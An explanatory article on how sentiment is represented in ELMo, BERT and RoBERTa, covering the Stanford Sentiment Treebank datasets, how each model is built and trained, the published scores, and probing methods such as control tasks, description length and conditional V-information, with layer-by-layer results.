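# What ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa Encode About Sentiment, and What Inspecting Them Shows About Understanding

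## Sentiment classification and the three encoders

Sentiment classification means deciding from the words of a text whether its writer is for or against something. A program assigns a film review, a product comment or a single sentence to one of a fixed set of classes. Binary classification has two classes, positive and negative, while fine-grained classification usually has five, from very negative to very positive. The program learns from examples that people have labelled and is usually judged by its accuracy, the share of new texts on which its answer matches the human label.

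In 2018 and 2019 three neural networks, ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, raised that accuracy. Each is an encoder, which turns every word of a sentence into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, here several hundred or more, and their values depend on the rest of the sentence. A classifier then uses the vectors to pick a class. Nobody can tell what the numbers encode by looking at them, so researchers have built a range of methods for finding out. People often cite the findings in arguments over whether such a model understands what it processes, and those arguments are hard to judge without knowing how the models work and what their test scores measured.

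### Why counting words is not enough

The simplest classifier counts. Someone draws up a list of positive words and a list of negative ones, and the program compares the totals.

"The movie was not terrible" contains one strongly negative word, so a classifier that counts positive and negative words labels it negative. Reversing the score of whatever follows "not" hardly helps, because that makes the sentence positive, and it does not praise the film. As *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin et al., 2013) points out, the sentence means only that the film was better than a terrible one.

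"The plot is slow and repetitive, but the cast is a joy" has two negative words and one positive word. Most readers would still take it as leaning positive, since "but" turns the first half into a concession and makes the second half the main point. The word "like" is positive in "I like it", but in "It plays like a two-hour trailer" it is a preposition and expresses no praise.

Socher and colleagues tested how well classifiers that count words can judge sentiment. Naive Bayes, a standard classifier that adds up evidence word by word, correctly labelled 81.8% of their test sentences as positive or negative. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well, so that "not good" is treated as a single item, raised this to 83.1%. But on a separate set of 21 positive sentences and their negations, the word-pair classifier detected the reversal only 19.0% of the time. The researchers also picked out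 131 test sentences in which the two sides of a "but" differ in sentiment. They counted a sentence as correct only if the classifier was right about both sides and about the part of the sentence that joins them. The word-pair classifier scored 27%, and their own network, which combined word vectors step by step along the grammatical structure, scored 41%. Those 131 sentences are about 6% of the full test set, so a classifier can fail most of them and still have a respectable average.

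### Movie Review, SST-5 and SST-2

Most research on the three encoders and sentiment uses the same collection of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee released it in 2005 as the Movie Review dataset, which contains 10,662 short extracts, half positive and half negative. Each extract is labelled with the overall verdict of the review it came from, even if the extract alone sounds neutral. The dataset has no official split between training and test material, so researchers usually divide it into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate, as *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) does.

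The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) relabels the Movie Review text. Socher and colleagues ran a parser over the extracts, which split some of them and produced 11,855 sentences, each with a tree dividing it into phrases and then single words. Paid online workers rated all 215,154 distinct phrases on a slider with 25 positions, with three workers rating each phrase. The phrases appeared in random order so that the words following a phrase in its sentence would not affect its rating. The labels record readers' reactions to the words alone, and readers found many of the sentences neutral, so a sentence can have one polarity in Movie Review and another in SST.

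SST-5 keeps five classes and has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for validation (checking a model during development) and 2,210 for testing. SST-2 drops the neutral sentences and merges the rest into two classes, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing.

Most later work uses the version of SST-2 in GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled to compare general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues describe its labels as sentence-level, but this version has 67,349 training items, according to *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025), and the treebank has only 6,920 training sentences that are not neutral. The other nine tenths of the items must therefore be phrases cut from those sentences and from the neutral ones. The treebank has enough phrases to account for them, since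 Potts (2022), in Stanford course material on the dataset, added the phrases to the training sentences, removed duplicates and counted 42,672 positive and 34,944 negative items. SST-2 items in GLUE average about ten tokens, while full SST sentences average 20.4 words, according to *SentiWords* (2015).

The validation and test items, by contrast, are whole sentences. A classifier trained on GLUE's SST-2 therefore learns from thousands of labeled short phrases but is tested only on complete sentences. Training on phrases does help. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) reports that BERT reached 53.0% on SST-5 after training on sentences and 55.1% after training on phrases. But because the training data may or may not include phrases, the dataset's name doesn't reliably identify what a model learned from. "Trained on SST-2" can mean 6,920 items,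 67,349, or the 98,794 that *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* gives for its phrase setting.

### From static to contextual vectors

Before 2018 most language systems used static word vectors. A method such as GloVe records which words occur near each other in a large collection of text and gives each word a single vector, so that words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. This is a problem for sentiment because antonyms often have the same neighbours ("a good film", "a bad film"), and Socher and colleagues note that vectors of this sort often fail to separate them. A static vector also cannot distinguish the verb "like" from the preposition, because words with the same spelling share a vector.

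Averaging the word vectors in a sentence doesn't help either, because the average is the same whatever order the words are in. Socher and colleagues tested a classifier of this type, which scored 80.1% on the two-class task and 32.7% on the five-class task, where plain Naive Bayes scored 41.0%.

A contextual embedding is a vector for a word in a particular sentence, computed from the whole sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, compares ELMo with GloVe using the word "play". The nearest neighbours of "play" among GloVe vectors include "game", "players" and "football". With ELMo, "play" in a sentence about Broadway is closest to "play" in another sentence about actors, and "play" in a baseball report is closest to a use of the word in praise of a ballplayer.

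### ELMo

ELMo is a language model, a network that learns by predicting words, so ordinary text without labels is enough to train it. Its main component is the LSTM, a type of network that moves through a sentence one word at a time and carries along a running summary of what it has processed. One chain of LSTMs runs forwards and predicts each word $t_k$ from those before it. Another runs backwards and predicts the same word from those after it. Training adjusts both together to maximise

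$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big),$$

the combined log-probability of the right words in the two directions.

The input to these chains is a vector of 512 numbers that ELMo builds from a word's letters, which means that even a misspelling or an invented word gets one. Above it lie two LSTM layers, each with 4,096 internal units and an output of 512 numbers per direction. Every word therefore has three vectors: one from the letters, which ignores context, and one from each LSTM layer, with the forward and backward halves joined end to end. A system that uses ELMo mixes the three:

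$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma\,(s_0 h_{k,0} + s_1 h_{k,1} + s_2 h_{k,2}).$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector of word $k$ at layer $j$. The weights $s_j$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The system learns $s_j$ and $\gamma$ for each task.

Peters and colleagues trained the network with ten passes over the One Billion Word Benchmark, a corpus of about 30 million sentences. They found that the second layer was slightly better for telling the senses of a word apart (69.0 against 67.4 on a standard score), while the first was slightly better for identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%). Because of these differences, a claim about what ELMo encodes has to specify a layer.

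### BERT

ELMo's language model processes left and right context separately, so the forward half of the vector for "slow" in the sentence about the cast contains no information about the "but" that comes later. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed that separation by using a transformer, a network that processes all the words at once. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention combines left and right context by updating every word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words. The network computes new weights for each sentence.

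Ordinary word prediction would be useless for training a bidirectional network like BERT, because information about the target word could travel through its neighbours and back to its own position. BERT's training procedure instead selects 15% of the positions at random and trains the network to predict the original word at each. It replaces 80% of the selected words with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask every selected word because the mask symbol never occurs when people later apply the model, so a network that had learned to work only around masks would be at a disadvantage. BERT also learned to decide whether one passage followed another in the original document or came from somewhere else.

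BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the adjustable values in the network). BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Both were trained on a collection of books with 800 million words and on the 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and splits rarer words into several pieces, so one word may correspond to several vectors. Anyone scoring how much each word contributes to a prediction must first put the pieces back together.

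### RoBERTa

RoBERTa uses BERT's design but is trained differently. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, set out to repeat BERT's training and concluded that the original had stopped far too early. They dropped the passage-matching task, chose new positions to mask each time a text was reused, filled every input with text up to the maximum length, and processed about 8,000 sequences per training step instead of BERT's 256. They also enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 pieces and expanded the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes by adding news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and story-like documents. The full model has 24 layers, like BERT-large, and 355 million parameters.

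The paper adds these changes in stages, so its scores on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2 show the effect of each. BERT-large scored 93.7%. The new recipe raised the score to 95.3% on roughly the same text, the extra text raised it to 95.6%, and training five times as long raised it to 96.4%. More than half of the total gain came before the extra text. The step from 95.3% to 95.6% amounts to fewer than three sentences, too few to support a conclusion about sentiment. In a smaller comparison with BERT-base, removing the passage-matching task changed the SST-2 score by 0.4 points or less.

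### Frozen and fine-tuned use

An encoder used for sentiment classification can be frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen encoder keeps its weights from pretraining (the word-prediction stage), and only a separate classifier is trained on the sentiment labels. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights using those labels.

Peters and colleagues kept ELMo frozen and fed its vectors into a sizeable sentiment network from earlier work, which had its own LSTM and attention mechanism. Their result therefore reflects that network as well as ELMo. Their paper uses "fine tuning" to mean one extra round of word prediction on the task's text, without its labels. On SST, this made ELMo much better at predicting the words of film reviews but barely changed validation accuracy.

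BERT's standard use is fine-tuning. The model places an artificial classification token, CLS for short, in front of every input. The top-layer vector at that position, the CLS vector $C$, stands for the whole sentence. The only new component is a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the class probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T}),$$

where softmax converts a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For the GLUE tasks Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data and let every parameter change. An hour on a single specialised processor was enough to reproduce any result in the paper.

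The CLS vector comes with a warning that is easy to miss, because it sits in a footnote. Before fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues write, it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, since its training was for the passage-matching task. RoBERTa dropped that task, which leaves the corresponding vector with no sentence-level training at all until someone fine-tunes the model. A study that looks for sentiment in a frozen CLS vector and finds little has perhaps only looked in the wrong place. The common alternative is to average the vectors $T_1,\dots,T_n$ of the words:

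$$\bar{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i.$$

Averaging static word vectors discards word order. Averaging contextual vectors loses less of this information, because the vector for "terrible" can differ when the word follows "not".

Whether an encoder is frozen or fine-tuned also determines what inspecting it can show. A frozen encoder must have learned whatever it encodes about sentiment from predicting words in general text, but a fine-tuned one may have learned it from the 67,349 labelled items.

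### Published scores

The accuracies below come from the original papers, except BERT's result on the five-class task, which comes from a later paper, *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha, 2019).

| Model | Use | Task | Sentences scored | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | frozen, in a larger network | SST-5 | test | 54.7% | Peters and colleagues |
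| ELMo | in an LSTM classifier with attention | SST-2 | test | 90.4% | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT-base | fine-tuned | SST-2 | test | 93.5% | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT-large | fine-tuned | SST-2 | test | 94.9% | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT-large | fine-tuned | SST-5 | test | 55.5% | Munikar and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned, one model | SST-2 | validation | 96.4% | Liu and colleagues |
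| RoBERTa | fine-tuned, 5 to 7 models combined | SST-2 | test | 96.7% | Liu and colleagues |

Nearly all of the gap between the headline sentiment scores in the original papers, 54.7% for ELMo and 94.9% for BERT, comes from testing ELMo on five classes (SST-5) and BERT on two (SST-2). Munikar and colleagues ran BERT-large on both tasks and got 93.1% on SST-2 and 55.5% on SST-5, a drop of 37.6 points. On SST-5, their BERT-large is less than a point ahead of ELMo, and their BERT-base, at 53.2%, is behind it.

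Even that comparison is loose, because ELMo was frozen beneath a purpose-built network, while BERT had a single added layer and all its weights were fine-tuned. Munikar and colleagues also removed punctuation and digits from the data, and Peters and colleagues trained only on phrases of four or more tokens. ELMo's score varied by about half a point between training runs.

RoBERTa's two figures need similar care. The higher one comes from combining the predictions of several models. The single-model figure comes from the validation sentences, which many papers use because, as *EmbBERT* (2025) explains, GLUE's organisers have not released the official test labels. For BERT-large on those same sentences, Liu and colleagues report 93.7% in one table and 93.2% in another. The two results differ by about four sentences, which suggests that a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better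 than another.

In 2026 the strongest language models are text-generating systems far larger than encoders of this kind. The encoders are still useful where memory is scarce, and *EmbBERT* describes a BERT-type model that needs less than two megabytes. Researchers also still use the encoders and their datasets. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* used SST-2 as a test case as late as October 2025.

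### Three questions that accuracy leaves open

RoBERTa's 96.4% accuracy means that it mislabelled about 31 of 872 sentences. Three different things are worth knowing about how it got the other 841 right, and the accuracy figure doesn't show any of them.

Researchers usually test whether sentiment can be read from an encoder's vectors by training a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict polarity from the frozen vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain sentiment information that a classifier can use, but the model's own classifier may not use it.

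To find out whether the classifier uses the sentiment information in the vectors, a researcher has to change either a word in the input or the vectors themselves and see whether the output changes. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the output depends on some other feature that happens to correlate with sentiment in film reviews.

A classifier that uses sentiment information may still use it incorrectly on new sentences. It may depend on the polarity of "joy", as it should, and still label "hardly a joy" positive. It may also have learned a shortcut, such as treating "like" as praise wherever it occurs, that works on most of SST-2 but fails on the sentence about the two-hour trailer.

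A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. A probe can detect a property in an encoder even when the classifier built on that encoder does not use it, and a classifier can use polarity and still get negation wrong.

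## Predicting sentiment from frozen vectors with linear classifiers

A probing score is hard to interpret because the probe itself is trained on labelled examples and can learn much of the task from them, whatever the encoder learned in pretraining.

### A probing experiment step by step

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, the 12-layer version of RoBERTa. They fed the items of GLUE's SST-2 through the frozen encoder and kept the vectors from one layer at a time. For each item they averaged the word vectors into a single vector $\bar v$ and trained a linear softmax classifier on it:

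$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\bar v + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per class, and $b$ holds one number per class. With two classes and vectors of 768 numbers, training adjusts only 1,538 values and leaves the encoder unchanged. The researchers then scored the probe on the 872 validation sentences, which were not used in training, and repeated the procedure for every layer.

They also needed a baseline, and used the encoder's own layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any context has entered them. A little algebra shows what a linear probe can do with these. If $w$ is the difference between the two rows of $W$, and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the vectors of the words, then

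$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot v_j .$$

The probe gives each word a score and averages the scores. At layer 0, "terrible" gets nearly the same score in every sentence, so the probe amounts to a learned list of positive and negative words. At higher layers, a word's score can change with its context.

The probe classified 80.8% of the sentences correctly using RoBERTa's layer 0, close to the 81.8% that Naive Bayes, which counts words, scored on SST's test sentences. Using layer 7, the best layer, it classified 87.7% correctly, or about 60 more sentences. The gain over layer 0 is better evidence about the encoder than the 87.7% alone.

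Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe finds only information that is easy to extract, so its failure doesn't show that the information is missing. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran linear probes on ELMo and BERT for seventeen tasks, none of them sentiment. ELMo's vectors scored only 29.4 on spotting grammatical errors. When the researchers gave the probe a hidden layer, which lets it combine features in non-linear ways, the score on the same encoder rose to 47.5. But a more powerful probe is also better at learning things that the encoder never learned.

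### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured that second danger. They worked with part-of-speech tags and the vectors of ELMo's first LSTM layer. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, then labelled each occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever its context. Such labels contain no grammar for an encoder to have learned. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, which it can then apply to new sentences containing the same words. Hewitt and Liang defined

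$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorise almost all the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

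Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to how the controls are built. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table with a default guess for unknown words, which makes the task rather trivial and not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can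 be responsible for success on random labels. If that were true, the choice of encoder would make no difference, but control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one whose weights were random. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognise words from the vectors. It is still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes and treats a low value as a sign that nobody can tell what the probe exploited.

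Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. Imagine a sender who has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and uses a probe to predict them. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end of the data. The total is

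$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for the labels, the numbers $t_1,\dots,t_S$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If the vectors display a property clearly, the probe learns it from the early blocks and the rest costs little. A probe that has to memorise word after word keeps paying.

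Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On the letter-based layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so it was a misleading measure of what the layer encodes. Code length ranked the tasks correctly, with a shorter code for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits). Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and code length in none. In a separate test, they replaced the weights of ELMo's LSTM layers with random values. Part-of-speech accuracy on the first LSTM layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

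### Random vectors and the value of context

All of those checks covered grammar and similar properties of words. They can't be applied directly to the sentiment of whole sentences, because if every sentence had a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new ones. A usable control would have to give each word a random polarity and label each sentence by the sum of its words' polarities. None of the sentiment studies discussed here did that.

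For a similar purpose, Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, kept the real labels but used random vectors. They compared frozen BERT-base vectors with GloVe vectors and with a list of 800 random numbers for each word, which only identifies the word. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which scans a sentence for short patterns of neighbouring words. On SST, accuracy was 91.6% with BERT's vectors, 85.2% with GloVe's and 80.4% with the random ones. The classifier can thus learn from the labels alone to get four sentences in five right, so only the improvement over that can be credited to a frozen encoder.

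Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed. The classifier using BERT's vectors, trained on 1/256 of the SST data, still beat the one using random vectors trained on all the data. With 1/64 of the data, it also beat the classifier using GloVe vectors trained on the full set.

Arora and colleagues then asked which sentences benefit most from contextual vectors. They measured three things: how far apart grammatically linked words stand, how many words never occurred in training, and how ambiguous the words are. For ambiguity they took, for each word $w_i$, the probability $p(+\mid w_i)$ that it is positive in the training data, averaged these probabilities over the sentence, and computed the entropy of a coin with that bias:

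$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(+\mid w_i), \qquad A = -\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

They split the validation sentences at the median of each measure and compared BERT's advantage over random vectors in the two halves. On SST, the advantage was 8.7 percentage points larger in the more ambiguous half, 7.4 points larger in the half with longer grammatical links, and 2.3 points larger in the half with more unseen words.

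The ambiguity result is more reliable than the one for grammatical distance. It held on all six sentence-classification datasets tested, while the grammatical distance result reversed on Movie Review, where BERT's advantage was 5.4 points smaller for the more complex sentences. SST is the same text with new labels, so sentence structure can't be the whole explanation.

The ambiguity measure $A$ is high when every word is neutral or ambiguous, but also when strongly positive and strongly negative words cancel out, as in "The plot is slow and repetitive, but the cast is a joy". The finding therefore covers mixed sentences as well as words with several senses. A convolutional network can learn short patterns such as "not terrible" by itself, so BERT's advantage here is in addition to whatever those patterns provide.

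### V-information and conditional probing

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between a barely correct prediction and a confident one. A finer measure is how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the label, in bits.

Mutual information is the classical measure of how much the vectors reveal about the label. An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that probing, understood as an estimate of mutual information, tells us little about an encoder. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They point out that replacing every sentence with an arbitrary serial number would preserve all the mutual information, but no simple classifier could use it. Encoders make information easier to use, which mutual information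 does not measure.

They therefore use V-information, a measure from earlier work by Xu and others that limits what the reader of the vectors can do. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of classifiers, for example all linear softmax classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ after the best member of the family has used a representation $R$ is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big],$$

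where $f[r](y)$ is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ when it receives the vector $r$. The information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

In practice, researchers train the probe to approximate the best classifier and estimate the average on held-out sentences. Each family of classifiers tests a different hypothesis about how the encoder arranges the information. A linear family tests whether a flat boundary separates the sentiment classes, while the Poincaré probe in the next section tests whether distances in a curved space encode sentiment.

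When positive and negative labels are balanced, a classifier without access to the vectors can do no better than give each class a probability of one half, for a log loss of 1 bit per sentence. If a probe gives 90% probability to its predicted class and is right nine times out of ten, its loss is $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits for each correct answer and $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits for each mistake. The average is 0.47 bits, so the vectors provide 0.53 bits of usable information per sentence.

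The usual way to compare a layer $\phi$ with a baseline $B$ is to subtract one information value from the other:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y).$$

This can miss something. Suppose that half of the sentences contain a plainly polar word and the other half depend on negation. Let $B$ reveal the class for the plain half only, and $\phi$ for the negated half only. Each leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so subtraction gives zero, as if $\phi$ had nothing to contribute. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on $B$ alone and another on $B$ and $\phi$ joined end to end:

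$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi).$$

With both vectors the probe can settle every sentence, and the result is $0.5-0=0.5$ bits, which is exactly what $\phi$ adds.

### Sentiment layer by layer in ELMo, RoBERTa and BERT

Hewitt and colleagues found that ELMo's first LSTM layer supplied 0.18 bits more information about SST-2 sentiment labels than its letter-based layer, and the second LSTM layer supplied 0.13 bits more. When they conditioned on the letter-based layer, the gains were 0.17 and 0.13 bits.

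For sentiment, unlike in the example above, the LSTM layers keep nearly everything a probe could get from the words alone and add to it. The second layer's figure for part of speech, however, rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits under conditioning, because that layer had lost some information about the words themselves.

The drop from 0.18 to 0.17 also gives a rough idea of the measurement error. In theory, conditioning can never lower the figure, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore one of them. The drop must therefore come from imperfect training or the limited sample, so differences of 0.01 between layers are not meaningful.

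The appendix of *Conditional probing* has RoBERTa-base's results for every layer. The gains in the table below are the differences between those published figures.

| Layer | Bits of uncertainty left | Gain over layer 0 | Gain conditioned on layer 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.643 | – | – | 80.8% |
| 1 | 0.645 | −0.002 | 0.006 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 84.5% |
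| 4 | 0.545 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 85.0% |
| 5 | 0.489 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 86.9% |
| 6 | 0.484 | 0.159 | 0.155 | 87.0% |
| 7 | 0.462 | 0.181 | 0.188 | 87.7% |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 86.8% |
| 9 | 0.494 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 86.0% |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 85.7% |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 85.0% |
| 12 | 0.583 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 84.3% |

RoBERTa's first two layers add almost nothing to the linear classifier's performance. Most of the gain comes between layers 2 and 5. Performance peaks at layer 7, and two thirds of the gain is lost by layer 12, so probing only the top layer would seriously underestimate what RoBERTa encodes about sentiment.

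If guessing has a loss of about 1 bit, a linear probe gains about 0.36 bits from the context-free vectors and about 0.54 from layer 7, RoBERTa's best layer. A list of word scores therefore provides roughly two thirds of what the probe can extract at that layer.

BERT's accuracy seems to change across layers differently from RoBERTa's. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) trained a logistic regression, which is the same kind of linear classifier when there are two classes, on the averaged vectors of each layer of BERT-base. On SST-2, its accuracy rose gradually until the last layers, without RoBERTa's long decline from the middle layers. According to a footnote, the trends for ELMo were similar, which is hard to reconcile with the drop that Hewitt and colleagues measured from ELMo's first LSTM layer to its second. The drop is more consistent with the work of Liu, Gardner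 and colleagues on grammar and meaning, which found ELMo's first LSTM layer more widely useful than the second.

Peters, Ruder and Smith also directly estimated the mutual information between BERT's pretrained vectors and the labels. The estimates were near zero at every layer, except for a small value at the last layer for SST-2. They can't be accurate, because a probe can't predict held-out labels better than chance unless the vectors contain information about them. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, which is another practical reason to measure what a specified classifier can extract.

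### What one word's vector contains about the phrases around it

An averaged vector can't show whether the sentiment of a sentence is present in each word's vector or only in all of them together. Slack, Hardey and Al Moubayed (2020), in *On the Hierarchical Information in a Single Contextualised Word Representation*, tested this with a single word at a time. Using SST's phrase labels, they trained linear classifiers to predict, from the vector of one word, the five-class sentiment of that word, of the phrase directly above it in the tree (its parent), of the two phrases above that, and of the whole sentence. These are some of their results, in percent:

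| Vector of one word | Word itself | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90.27 | 60.28 | 47.53 | 39.96 | 28.81 |
| BERT-base, layer 0 | 92.82 | 60.10 | 47.49 | 39.94 | 32.26 |
| BERT-base, layer 1 | 92.84 | 60.64 | 48.90 | 42.50 | 37.07 |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | 89.76 | 63.35 | 53.94 | 48.36 | 40.82 |
| BERT-base, layer 10 | 89.32 | 63.12 | 53.65 | 48.42 | 41.25 |
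| BERT-base, layer 12 | 88.33 | 62.69 | 53.29 | 48.15 | 42.16 |

Probes predict the sentiment of larger phrases best from higher layers: layer 1 for the word itself, layer 9 for its parent and grandparent, layer 10 for the great-grandparent and layer 12 for the sentence. In higher layers, a word's vector contains more information about its context and less about the word itself. The 42.16% for whole sentences is striking because the probe uses only one word's vector, while plain Naive Bayes scored 41.0% on the five-class task using every word in the sentence.

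BERT's layer 0 uses no context, like GloVe, but scores 3.5 points higher on whole sentences, so context accounts for about 10 of the 13 points between GloVe and layer 12. Scores for single words are high for every kind of vector, probably because most words are neutral and a classifier can do well by labeling them neutral. Words near the top of the tree have no great-grandparent, so the right answer for them is "None", and this part of the great-grandparent task tests the shape of the tree, not sentiment.

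Slack and colleagues report in their abstract that LSTM and transformer encoders performed similarly. However, the paper is a two-page student abstract whose only table covers BERT and GloVe, and it contains no ELMo figures to support the comparison.

Xu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Pre-trained BERT for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about single words. They studied aspects, the things that reviewers praise or criticise, such as a laptop's screen. They continued BERT-base's pretraining on more than 20 gigabytes of Amazon and Yelp reviews, then plotted the vectors of aspect words in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Laptop words separated from restaurant words, and different kinds of software grouped together, but aspects that reviewers liked did not separate from those they disliked.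 Only 2 to 4 of the model's 144 attention heads (the units that carry out self-attention) linked aspects with their context or with opinion words. Xu and colleagues concluded that few of BERT's features encode opinion.

Their explanation is the pretraining task. To fill the gap in "The ___ is clear", BERT has to predict "screen". The positive tone of "clear" does little to help, and the network may have to remove that tone before the top layer, whose output must match a context-free vector for "screen".

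Yet a linear probe on the same aspect vectors predicted polarity with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 83%. A t-SNE plot shows the differences that dominate the space, which here are differences of topic, while a probe can detect a weaker pattern spread over many dimensions. Xu and colleagues did find that many features correlated with sentiment but none stood out. Without a context-free baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 83% reflects the opinion expressed in the sentence and how much reflects, say, reviewers' tendency to complain about batteries.

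In *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided the vectors of each RoBERTa layer into two clusters without using any labels, then checked how well the clusters matched positive and negative tweets. The match was between 50% and 57% for layers 1 to 9, barely better than chance, and about 80% at layer 12. Sentiment information was available from the start, since a probe got 80.8% from layer 0, but clustering detects whether sentiment is the *main* division among the vectors. The model had also been fine-tuned on tweets labelled for sentiment. Fine-tuning trains the top of the network to separate those two classes, so the jump near the end is to be expected.

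### Comparing the three encoders

No study seems to have probed ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa for sentiment using the same setup. Several studies cover one or two of these models, but they use different vectors and classifiers.

Peters, Ruder and Smith also made the fairest comparison of ELMo and BERT. They fed all the frozen layers of each model into the same classifier, a sizeable network with its own attention mechanism. ELMo reached 91.8% accuracy on the SST-2 test sentences and BERT-base reached 93.0%, a difference of about 22 sentences out of 1,821. Because the classifier was so strong, these scores don't show how easily a linear probe could have found the sentiment information.

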